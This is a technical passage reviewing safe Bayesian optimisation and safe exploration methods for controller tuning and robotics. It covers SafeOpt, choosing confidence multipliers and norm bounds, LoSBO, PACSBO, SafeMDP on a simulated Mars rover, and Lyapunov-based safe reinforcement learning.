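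The safety guarantee requires that the seed settings are safe, L is valid, the noise is bounded, and β is large enough for the band to contain f at every candidate in every round. How large β must be depends on the bound B on the RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all the implementations they know of use a heuristic β instead, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

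The convergence statement depends on a further quantity, the *information gain* γₜ. This is the most that t trials, placed as informatively as possible, could tell an engineer about f under the chosen kernel. In the notation used here, the guarantee takes effect at the first t for which

t/(βₜ²·γₜ) ≥ C·(N + 1)/e².

Here N is the number of candidates that the algorithm could reach with perfect measurements, and C depends only on the noise. The proof divides the run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, the algorithm always tests the most uncertain maximiser or expander, so the largest remaining uncertainty shrinks. Once the uncertainty is below e for every expander, either the certified set grows or it already contains every reachable candidate. Each time the set grows, it gains at least one of the N candidates, so there are at most N + 1 stages.

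The left side of the inequality increases only if γₜ grows much more slowly than t. If the kernel treats neighbouring settings as almost unrelated, nearly every trial at a new setting adds a full share of information, and γₜ grows about as fast as t until every candidate has been tried. For the bell-shaped kernel on m dials, the standard bound on γₜ grows like (log t)^(m+1). Going from 100 trials to 10,000 doubles log t, so this bound rises fourfold with one dial and 128-fold with six. With six dials, the bound therefore grows faster than the number of trials, which rises a hundredfold, and βₜ grows as well. The proof still guarantees eventual convergence, but it gives little information about what happens within the number of trials that anyone would run on a real machine.

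### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to apply SafeOpt to a real robot. A small commercial quadrotor had to move one metre sideways, and SafeOpt tuned two gains of its position controller, which set how strongly the controller responded to position and velocity. The score combined errors in position and motion with control effort over five seconds. SafeOpt had 10,000 candidate pairs of gains to choose from, including some that would certainly cause a crash. The seed was a pair that flew stably but poorly.

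They set the threshold a little below the score of this seed, so that the seed had some margin to spare.

They also removed L, which they saw as one more parameter to tune. Their version certifies a setting when its own lower bound μ − βσ reaches τ. Sui and colleagues had already noted that one could certify settings this way in practice. In the brake example, this rule certified settings within 0.83 units of a single trial with 2 m to spare. To find expanders, the algorithm adds an imaginary trial at x with the result u(x), recomputes the Gaussian process, and checks whether any new setting passes.

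With β = 2, the algorithm ran 30 trials, and none fell below the threshold. The first few were close to the seed, the next ones spread out to enlarge the certified set, and later ones clustered around the best gains. The final controller responded quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the pair of gains that had the most uncertain predicted performance, and that pair makes the quadrotor unstable.

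Dropping L still leaves an assumption about smoothness, which now comes entirely from the kernel. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) prove in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* that the algorithm still stays safe with high probability if the confidence bounds are valid. They say it is difficult to prove that the algorithm explores everything reachable. A practical advantage of this version is that a disappointing trial can remove nearby settings from the certified set, because the algorithm uses only the current bounds.

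### Several constraints

In the 30-trial experiment, the score also served as the safety margin. This worked because the score penalised control effort, so dangerously high gains also scored badly. In later flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a different controller, whose two settings were a time constant and a damping ratio, and scored it by tracking error alone. With the score again the only safety margin, the algorithm classified very short time constants as safe, although these make the quadrotor manoeuvre aggressively and amplify measurement noise. They stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

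The problem arose partly because tracking error doesn't penalise high gains, and partly because a crash makes the score drop abruptly, while the Gaussian process assumes the score changes smoothly. This is the same kind of failure as in the example with L = 0.5, because the actual drop was steeper than the model allowed.

Their remedy was a version of SafeOpt with several constraints, which they had first released in 2016. It fits a model to the score and to each safety margin. A setting joins the certified set only if it passes on every margin, and each trial tests the maximiser or expander with the largest uncertainty in any of these functions. The two-part guarantee carries over, although γ grows faster because each trial now yields several measurements.

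For the quadrotor, the engineers added a rotation speed limit of 0.5 radians per second. Fast rotation is a sign that the quadrotor is oscillating around its target, and the rotation speed changes gradually as the gains increase, so it gives some warning before a crash. With this limit, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous time constants and improved tracking by increasing the damping instead. The engineers had to supply the limit themselves, because they could not have learned from the tracking data that they should measure rotation.

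The same framework can include conditions that the engineer doesn't control, such as flying speed or battery level. The kernel then specifies how similar two conditions are, so trials under one provide information about the other. Berkenkamp and colleagues had the quadrotor fly circles at 1 m/s and used the results to speed up tuning at 1.8 m/s. The guarantee extends to these conditions if every condition that occurs has at least one certified setting. If a condition has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert for one.

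### Tuning many settings at once

The quadrotor experiment used 100 values per gain. At that resolution, six gains would give a trillion candidates. A coarser grid is easier to search but may leave the algorithm stuck at its seed, as in the example with candidates 0.5 apart. Finding the expanders is also slow, because the algorithm has to check how a trial at each certified candidate could affect the uncertified ones.

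Several methods avoid the full grid. The SafeOpt software library includes a version that searches with particle swarms, in which a group of candidate points moves through the space of settings. LineBO optimises along one line at a time, so each search is one-dimensional. The method in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* chooses the next trial directly from the Gaussian process, without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) describe LoS-GP-UCB in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. This method runs a local search from many random starting points and certifies settings as safe using only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound. They also mention ongoing work on an automotive tracking controller.

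These methods reduce the computation needed for the search, but the number of trials needed to learn f still grows with the number of gains. An *additive* Gaussian process needs fewer trials because it assumes more about f. In the simplest case, it models the margin as a sum of curves, one for each gain. Suppose two settings have the same values for five gains but differ by two units in the sixth. With the bell-shaped kernel used earlier, the ordinary six-dimensional model gives their margins a correlation of 0.14. A purely additive model in which all gains matter equally gives 0.86, because five of the six curves contribute the same amount to both margins. Each trial therefore provides information about many more settings. But if two gains are harmless separately and dangerous together, a purely additive model cannot represent the interaction, and it may certify the dangerous combination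 based on trials that varied each gain separately. Adding terms for pairs or larger groups of gains allows the model to represent such interactions, but it then needs more data.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, combine additive models with two separate stages in SafeCtrlBO. The method uses a fixed number of trials to enlarge the certified set, then looks for the best setting inside it. StageOpt (2018) had already split SafeOpt in this way, while a 2019 method does the opposite and learns whether a setting is safe only when this is needed to improve the score. In its first stage, SafeCtrlBO picks the most uncertain setting near the boundary of the certified set instead of computing the expanders. This shortcut can waste trials if uncertainty doesn't increase towards the boundary, but it doesn't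 weaken the safety guarantee, because every setting it picks is already certified.

They first tested it on three artificial functions with two, six and ten settings, running each method 100 times per function. None of the safe methods broke a threshold. A method that ignored safety found better settings, but it broke the threshold in about 7% of its trials with two settings, 19% with six and 63% with ten.

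The hardware test used an electric motor whose speed depends on three linked controllers with two gains each. The score rewarded reaching a target speed quickly, with little overshoot and little remaining error. The score, the remaining speed error and the energy of the control signal each had a threshold, but only the energy threshold protects the hardware. Each method had five runs of 100 trials. The table shows how well each method's best controller performed and how many threshold violations the method had over all five runs.

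| Method | Overshoot (rad/s) | Remaining error (rad/s) | Settling time (s) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial controller | 11.8 | 0.07 | 0.30 | – |
| SafeOpt with swarms | 3.3 | 0.42 | 1.72 | 39 |
| StageOpt with swarms | 6.1 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 61 |
| LineBO, along coordinates | 9.7 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1* |
| LineBO, along descent directions | 1.0 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 4* |
| LineBO, along random directions | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 5* |
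| SafeCtrlBO | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 39 |

\* These methods monitored only the score threshold, so their counts are not comparable with the others.

SafeCtrlBO found the best controller overall, cutting the overshoot by more than 90% without slowing the motor's response. Replacing the expanders with boundary settings reduced the time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds. The contribution of the additive assumption is less clear, because the model in this test included interactions among all six gains. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical advantage in high dimensions is weaker in that case.

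The 39 violations are harder to reconcile with the theory. Under a guarantee like SafeOpt's, a whole run will probably contain no violations, whereas SafeCtrlBO averaged almost eight per run. Some may be due to noise, since a measured value can fall below a threshold when the true one does not. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain that most were violations of the score threshold, which mean only that the motor was sluggish or overshot, and they report none of the energy limit. But the algorithm applied the same kind of confidence bound to all three thresholds. If the bounds on score and speed error were too narrow, the energy limit may have held only because the motor seldom came close to it.

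Their formula for how many trials would be enough to explore the whole reachable region also gives numbers far larger than they ran. For a purely additive model with six gains and a region just one length-scale wide for each gain, the formula gives 5⁶ = 15,625 trials to bring the uncertainty everywhere down to half the typical effect of a single gain. A length-scale here is the distance over which the margin changes appreciably. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so fewer trials may well be enough, but nothing proves that 100 will be.

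Engineers now use Bayesian optimisation to tune many kinds of controller. The work cited in a recent review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), ranges from room heating to autonomous racing. Some machines need more protection from the algorithm itself than others. On the motor, software or a supervisor can often stop a bad trial before it does damage. For a drone, where one unsafe setting can cause a crash, Wang, Zheng and colleagues advise against relying on safe Bayesian optimisation as the only protection. For safety-critical machines in general, they recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown or a model-based safety filter.

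## Setting the smoothness constants

SafeOpt's safety guarantee holds only if the band μ ± βσ contains the true margin, so β must be large enough. To calculate such a β, an engineer has to supply a kernel, a bound B on the margin's RKHS norm under that kernel, and a bound R on the measurement noise. If any of these is wrong, the stated probability of safety no longer applies.

### Calculating the multiplier

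Fiedler and colleagues use the formula

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

which follows from results in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori.

The first term, B, accounts for how the margin may vary between trials. Even with perfect measurements, a function of norm B can differ from the prediction by up to Bσ.

The second term allows for noise. R limits the size of the measurement errors. This condition holds if the instrument is never off by more than R, or if its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation R. λ is the assumed noise variance used to weight the measurements in the Gaussian process. Setting it to R² makes the factor R/√λ equal to 1. δ is the permitted probability that the band fails somewhere at some time during the run.

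K is the kernel matrix, a table of the kernel's values for every pair of trials, and I is the identity matrix of the same size. The determinant, det, is a single number that grows with each trial, and grows faster if the trials are at very different settings. With λ = 0.01 and the bell-shaped kernel used earlier, it is 101 after one trial, 201 after two trials at the same setting, and about 10,200 after two trials far apart. Older formulas used the information gain γₜ here, which is awkward to compute, whereas the determinant uses only the trials the engineer ran.

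In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) derive the bound with the square root of the determinant, which makes β slightly smaller. The version above is therefore wider than necessary, but still valid.

If R = 0.1 m, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the noise term is 4.3, so with B = 5 the formula gives β = 9.3. The brake trial that left 2 m to spare then certifies settings within 0.19 units, compared with 0.82 units when β = 2.

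A bell 2 m high has a norm of 2, and no function with a smaller norm reaches that height. B must therefore be about 2 before the noise term is added, so no choice of B could have produced β = 2 here. Yet published implementations have usually fixed β at 2, as in the quadrotor flights, or at 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the older formulas, whose bands were often too wide to allow any exploration. They accept that a fixed β has worked well on real robots, but they object that users can't tune it by trial and error, because β protects the machine during the first trial.

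### What a wrong multiplier does

Fiedler and colleagues first checked how often the band with β = 2 fails. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy measurements per data set at inputs between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process used the same kernel that had generated the functions, so the model was right in every respect except β. On average, the band failed to contain the function in 2727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3882 across functions.

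This figure needs careful interpretation because the inputs lay in [0, 1] but the check covered [−2, 2]. The kernel's length-scale was only 0.14, so the measurements give almost no information about inputs half a unit outside the sampled range. The band there is ±2, while a function of norm 10 may reach ±10. Whether a function leaves the band in that region depends little on the noise, so some functions would probably fail on nearly every data set and others on very few. The standard deviation is consistent with this explanation, since it can be at most about 4450 when the average is 2727.

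A bound that fails far from the data need not harm a machine, because SafeOpt uses the lower bound only at settings it has already certified. So Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself, with a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope and a threshold a little below the function's average, which made some settings unsafe. In 10,000 runs on one function, 2862 broke the constraint with β = 2. None did when they computed β from the formula with δ = 0.01 and the correct norm of 10. When they understated the norm as 2.5, 1338 runs broke the constraint.

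That function was the worst of 100, and the table gives the results for all of them. "Final performance" compares the setting SafeOpt would recommend with the best one, measuring both from the threshold.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
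| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%, but this doesn't show that the guarantee held. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, because an engineer has one machine and doesn't know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

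The correct norm is safe, but almost a third of the runs using it never started exploring. Doubling it to 20, which is also a valid bound, raised that share to more than two thirds. The performance figures understate this drawback because the experimenters placed each seed on the same stretch of safe settings as the best setting, so a run that never moved could still score well.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is a cautious optimiser that doesn't enforce hard constraints. I think this also describes the quadrotor and motor experiments.

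### Why nobody can look up the norm

The safe choice is a B equal to or slightly above the true norm, but engineers have no source for such a value.

One way to see why is to split the margin into waves of different lengths. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* gives the squared norm as a sum over such components,

‖f‖² = Σ wⱼ²/vⱼ,

where wⱼ is the size of component j and vⱼ is the weight that the kernel gives it (*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) writes the weights as eigenvalues). For common kernels, vⱼ falls rapidly towards zero as the waves get shorter, so even a small amount of fine ripple makes the norm large.

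With the bell-shaped kernel used earlier, halving the wavelength of a long, even ripple from two units to one multiplies its norm by about 1,600. A 1 cm ripple that repeats every unit therefore adds as much to the norm as a 16 m ripple that repeats every two units. An engineer can rule out the 16 m ripple but can hardly rule out the 1 cm one, even though it barely affects whether the car stops in time.

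Fiedler and colleagues review the other known ways of writing the norm and find none that can be used to calculate a number from realistic engineering knowledge. Some use the function's values at finitely many points, but these require exact values and give only lower bounds on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the problem has drawn little attention because many other kernel methods need the norm to be finite but don't use its value.

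Recent work still takes the bound as given. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes B is known, and *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) calls tighter certified bounds an open problem. For its experiments, *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) takes a bound from an earlier method, raises it to be cautious, and checks empirically that the resulting error bounds hold. That is reasonable for a test system that can be sampled freely, but an engineer can't run that check on an untested machine.

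A very high guess for B can make the band too wide to be useful. With B = 25 in the brake example, β is 29.3. At the tested setting, the model predicts 1.98 m to spare with σ near 0.1 m, so the lower bound is −0.94 m. Although the engineer has just measured 2 m to spare with an instrument accurate to 10 cm, she would need two more trials at the same setting before the band could confirm that it is safe. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a guess of five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting it could try. Because the true norm is unknown, nobody can tell which guesses are high.

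### The wrong kernel or length-scale

Because the norm depends on the kernel, the wrong kernel can leave no valid finite B. Suppose the true margin is a single Gaussian bump with a length-scale of 1. Under a Gaussian kernel with the same length-scale, the margin's norm equals its height. If the kernel's length-scale is √2 or more, the norm is infinite, so overestimating the length-scale by a factor of about 1.4 is enough to make every finite B invalid.

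The formula for β requires the margin itself to have a finite norm. Common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but this doesn't guarantee that the margin meets the requirement, because a close approximation may have a finite norm when the margin doesn't.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect with Matérn kernels, a common family that allows rougher functions than the bell-shaped kernel. They gave SafeOpt the correct norm and a length-scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average can't exceed the worst case, but each is about ten times the permitted 1%. A length-scale five times too short mainly made exploration worse.

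Using the wrong kernel family mattered less. When they generated functions from a Matérn kernel and modelled them with a bell-shaped kernel of the same length-scale, performance hardly changed. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because those functions have infinite norm under the bell-shaped kernel. They suspect that choosing the right length-scale matters more than choosing the right family.

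Users often re-estimate the length-scale as trials come in. Fiedler and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, and they note that theory for it is only slowly emerging.

### Certifying with a slope limit alone

Their own proposal, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), removes the kernel and the norm from the safety argument. After measuring a margin y at setting x, LoSBO certifies another setting x′ only if

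y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where E is a limit that the measurement error never exceeds. This is the earlier rule for a single trial with an imperfect instrument. It is safe because the true margin at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′, which leaves f(x′) at or above τ.

The seed settings are safe by assumption, and each new setting is safe by this argument, so every trial is safe. This conclusion is certain if L and E are valid, so the guarantee has no δ. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials, so users can tune β freely, even during a run.

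The rule is also less cautious than the band. With the bell-shaped kernel, a norm of at most 5 implies a slope of at most 5 per unit. Given L = 5 and E = 0.1 m, LoSBO certifies settings within 0.38 units of the brake trial, twice the 0.19 units that the band allows with B = 5. A bound on the slope doesn't imply a bound on the norm, since a function with gentle slopes can have fine ripples that make its norm enormous, so setting L requires less knowledge than setting B.

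On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations. Only 0.018% of its runs never started exploring, and its final performance was 90.90%, against 82.45% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. Both algorithms received an L computed from the true function, which an engineer would not know.

LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best safely reachable setting, because the proof requires using the model in the safety decisions. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, though they found no such function in their experiments.

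LoSBO also makes less use of repeated trials. SafeOpt averages them, so its band narrows, whereas LoSBO applies its rule to each reading separately, so a second trial at the same setting helps only if its reading is higher than the first.

The noise limit is also restrictive, because normally distributed errors have no upper limit. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the engineer sets E = 0.3 m, about one reading in 740 is too high by more than E. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 13%. Such a reading would not always lead to an unsafe trial, but the proof no longer covers a run that contains one.

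Even when E is valid, a safe setting close to the threshold can give a reading below it, and an operator may then stop the machine unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues suggest making E twice the noise limit, which keeps every reading above the threshold but makes the certified set smaller. They did this in their experiments.

Fiedler and colleagues say in their 2025 summary that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. For the brakes, suppose the setting is the deceleration a, so the margin is the gap minus v²/(2a). Its slope with respect to a is v²/(2a²). If the speed never exceeds 20 m/s and a never falls below 4 m/s², the slope never exceeds 12.5 m for each m/s², so the engineer has a valid L without running any trials. The engineer can't calculate a norm from those two limits in a similar way.

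Few machines have such a simple formula, though. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. A value of L that is too small certifies unsafe settings, as in the earlier example with L = 0.5, and LoSBO has no other safeguard against this.

### Estimating the norm from trials

Two methods try to learn the norm during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts from the norm of the model's mean prediction μ, which it can compute exactly. The norm of μ approaches the true norm from below as the number of trials grows, so using it directly would be unsafe. *PACSBO* instead trains a small neural network on artificial functions of known norm to predict the true norm from the norm of μ and the density of the trials.

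The network's prediction carries no guarantee, so they check it against random functions. Each function is a sum of kernel bumps. The trials partly fix the bumps' heights and positions so that the function passes close to the measurements, and the rest is random. The estimate B must be at least the average norm of these functions, plus an allowance for having drawn only finitely many. If the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions, a B that passes this check is a valid bound with probability at least 1 − δ, which they set to 90%.

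In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required a B of 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The value after 5 trials mostly reflects the user's choice of the number and height of the bumps in the random functions. The functions had 100 bumps with heights between −1 and 1, which gives a typical norm of √(100/3), or about 5.8, before any trials.

They also ran PACSBO with bump heights limited to 0.04, on a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 made unsafe trials on this function, and PACSBO didn't. But with bumps this small, the typical norm of the random functions was only about 0.23 before any trials, far below the true norm, so the check gave little protection. The neural network probably kept PACSBO safe. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, PACSBO tuned two gains without a failure in 15 samples. The paper leaves a proof of safety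 for the whole algorithm to future work.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues provides that proof. At each step, it draws 1,000 random functions, discards some of those with the largest norms, and sets B to the largest remaining norm. With their settings, it may discard nearly 80. The key assumption is that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, B is valid with probability at least 90%, and this statement holds with 99% confidence. Combined with a 1% allowance for noise, the probability that all trials in a run are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Even if the assumption is true, the guarantee allows an unsafe trial in about one run in nine.

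The paper's algorithm listing also keeps the larger of the old and new estimates, while its proof uses the smaller. If the algorithm kept the smaller, a single estimate that is too low would keep the value too low for the rest of the run.

The estimate was too low only twice in a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. On a function with a norm of 5, the method stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt with B = 25 didn't find it in the time allowed, and SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe trials. In six simulated control tasks with one to eight settings, the method improved every controller without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small norm often broke the constraint, for example by crashing a lunar lander. On a real Furuta pendulum, all 30 trials were safe.

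These results are encouraging, but the 200 artificial functions were sums of random bumps, much like the functions that produced the estimate. They test the calculation but give little evidence about whether a real machine fits the assumption. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption implies a "sampling oracle", meaning that one could draw functions from the same source as the machine's true function, and that in practice their random functions impose a prior belief about the machine.

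That belief is narrower than it looks. They note that their settings allow norms of up to 500, but reaching 500 would take 500 bumps of full height, all with the same sign and at the same place. Before any trials, a typical draw has a norm of √(500/3), or about 13.

### Trials that must already be safe

Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from trials on the machine when the constraint is hard, because each trial has to be safe and the engineer needs L to know which trials are safe.

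LoSBO avoids the circularity only if L comes from a source other than the trials, such as the braking formula or a simulator. If an engineer runs a few trials, takes the steepest slope she has seen and adds 10%, the reasoning is circular again.

The norm estimates partly avoid this problem. Their first trials are at seed settings, which are safe by assumption, and with so few measurements the random functions keep B high. The danger comes later, when more trials lower B, because all of those trials lie in the certified set, where the margin may change much more gradually than it does just outside.

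Tokmak and colleagues give an example of how abrupt the change can be. Suppose a controller setting a multiplies the system's error by a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a = 0.9999 has reduced the error to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while a = 1.0001 has made it 22,000 times larger. Trials at settings somewhat below 0.9999 would all end with almost no error, and would not show how close those settings are to the point where the error starts to grow.

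They use this example to argue for local norms. Their method estimates a separate norm in small regions around each trial, so that a distant cliff doesn't needlessly slow exploration near the seed. This is sensible when the cliff is far away. But if it lies inside the region and beyond the last trial, the measurements don't show it, and only the random functions can keep B high enough. These functions have fewer bumps in smaller regions. In one dimension, the functions for a region a tenth as wide start with about 50 bumps instead of 500, and a typical norm of about 4 instead of 13.

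So trials can sharpen a prior belief about smoothness, but that belief must be roughly right before the first trial. The same is true of the length-scale. If an engineer fits it to trials from a part of the range where the output changes slowly, it may come out too long. That error led to violations in about a tenth of the runs by Fiedler and colleagues. Older records from the same kind of machine can help if they include settings past the point where safety drops sharply, because those unsafe trials have already been run.

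## Exploring when actions have lasting consequences

Unlike a system tuned with SafeOpt, which is reset before every trial, a robot exploring a building has to travel to a place to measure the safety margin there, and every state on the way must be safe too. If it checks only whether f(x) ≥ τ, it can reach a place it can't leave. The constraint set and the safe set, which are the same for settings, therefore differ again.

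### Getting there and back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of a system that moves between states depending on the actions it takes. In their version, there are finitely many states, each action leads to one known next state, and only the margin f is unknown. A new state joins the certified set only if it passes three tests:

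1. **Margin.** The lower bound on f at some certified state, minus L times the distance to the new state, is at least τ. This is SafeOpt's rule.
2. **Reach.** A single action leads to the new state from a certified one.
3. **Return.** Some sequence of actions leads from the new state back to the certified set, and every state along the way passes the margin test.

SafeMDP then lists the expanders, as SafeOpt does, and picks the most uncertain one. The robot takes the shortest safe path there and measures f, and the algorithm updates its Gaussian process.

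Suppose a robot is inspecting a factory hall and must stay out of cells that are too hot for it. The margin f is how many degrees a cell is below the robot's limit, τ is zero, and the temperature changes by at most 10 degrees from one cell to the next. Cells A, B and C form a row on a raised floor. On the lower floor, D lies next to B, and E lies next to both D and C. The robot can move freely along each floor. It can drop from B to D but can't climb back up, and it can use a ramp between C and E in both directions. The robot has certified A, B and C, with lower bounds on f of 15, 12 and 6 degrees.

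| New cell | Margin | Reach | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Passes: 12 − 10 = 2 | Passes: drop from B | Fails: the only exit is E |
| E | Fails: 6 − 10 = −4 | Passes: ramp from C | Ramp to C |

D is cool enough and easy to reach, but its only exit leads through E, which may be too hot. A robot that skipped the return test could enter D and then have to either stay there or risk going through E.

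If the upper bound at C is 16 degrees, C is an expander, because a good measurement there could certify E. So the robot goes to C and measures again. If this raises the lower bound at C to 11 degrees, E passes the margin test with 1 degree to spare. The robot can then return from D to C through E, so D and E join the certified set together. If the lower bound stays below 10 degrees, the robot never enters D.

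The return test is stricter than the requirement that a state belong to the safe set. If the robot can park in D indefinitely without breaking a limit, D belongs to the safe set. SafeMDP still rejects D because a robot stuck there could not explore further.

### A rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, using a height map with a resolution of one metre. The rover, modelled on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, can climb slopes of up to 30° and isn't given the heights in advance. The researchers set the safety threshold at 25°, which allows a climb of 47 cm per one-metre step, although the rover could manage 58 cm. Because a slope may be safe to descend but not to climb, they gave each move its own safety margin and treated moves as additional states.

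The rover started on fairly flat ground near a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. Each strategy ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Stayed safe and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the return test | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| Without the margin test | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
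| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The second and third rows show why SafeMDP needs both tests. Without the return test, the rover never attempted a dangerous slope but still got stuck. Without the margin test, it had a return path only in theory, because the map of possible moves ignores slopes.

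SafeMDP's guarantee resembles SafeOpt's, but the algorithm eventually certifies all the states the robot can safely reach and return from, as far as its measurement accuracy allows, rather than finding the best setting. The guarantee requires a very cautious confidence multiplier. With δ = 1% and measurement noise a tenth of the function's typical size, the paper's formula gives a multiplier of at least 260 after the first measurement. The experiment instead uses a constant equivalent to a multiplier of about 1.4 in that formula.

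They explain that this choice aims for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. The difference matters over 525 rounds, because if each round had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 99.5%. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration.

### Learning the dynamics with a Lyapunov function

SafeMDP requires the outcome of each action to be known in advance. A rover that slides on loose sand may end up in a cell that hasn't passed the tests, or its planned way back may fail. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) allow for this by learning the dynamics. They start from an approximate physical model and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors. For a state x and an action u, the combined model predicts the next state μ(x, u) with uncertainty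 σ(x, u).

Their safety check uses a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. For a pendulum, the goal could be standing upright and still. Suppose a policy π lowers V at every step from every state where V is at most c. The system then can't leave this region, because V would have to rise, and it eventually settles at the goal. Control engineers call such a region a *region of attraction*. This condition is stricter than the one for a barrier function, which lets the system move around inside the set. If there is a separate constraint, such as a maximum angle, the region must also lie within the constraint set.

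Since the model can be wrong and a computer can't check infinitely many states, they check a grid of states that forms an ε-net. At each grid point with V(x) ≤ c, they require

V(μ(x, π(x))) + L_V·β·σ(x, π(x)) < V(x) − K·ε.

The left side is the highest value V could have after the step. L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, so a prediction error of at most βσ changes V by at most L_V·β·σ.

The term K·ε covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a state within ε of it changes V by at most L_V·ε. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π·ε, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. State and action together therefore change by at most (1 + L_π)·ε. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_F, V after the step changes by at most L_V·L_F·(1 + L_π)·ε. Adding the two effects gives

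K = L_V + L_V·L_F·(1 + L_π).

Suppose a cart should come to rest at position zero, and the policy moves it half the remaining distance at each step. With V(x) = |x|, L_V = 1, L_F = 1 and L_π = 0.5, K is 2.5. On a grid with ε = 0.1 m, the required reduction at x = 1 m is 0.25 m. The model predicts a new distance of 0.5 m, so the check passes if the prediction error βσ is below 0.25 m. With ε = 0.01 m, it passes if the error is below 0.475 m.

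A finer grid therefore certifies more with the same data, but the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of state variables, as it does for any ε-net.

Close to the goal, the check fails even with a perfect model. On the coarser grid, a cart less than 0.5 m from the goal would improve by less than the 0.25 m that the check requires. The finer grid reduces this zone to 0.05 m but doesn't eliminate it, so the seed set has to cover it. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy already known to bring the system to the goal from a small region around it. Engineers might design this policy using the approximate physical model.

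### Exploring inside the region of attraction

The system may deviate from the policy to collect new data. An exploratory action may even raise V, provided it is sufficiently certain that the next state will have V ≤ c, because the policy can take over from there. If the certified region extends to 1 m, the cart can safely move from 0.6 m to a predicted 0.8 m as long as the prediction error is at most 0.2 m.

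The algorithm picks the most uncertain state and action in the region, measures the result, updates the model and adjusts the policy to enlarge the region. Each check uses only a one-step prediction, so model errors don't build up over a long simulated run.

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and exploration never leaves it. An idealised version of the algorithm also eventually finds everything that an algorithm with the same Lyapunov function and Lipschitz constants could safely find. The certified region must have the shape V ≤ c, so a poorly chosen V can still limit what is found.

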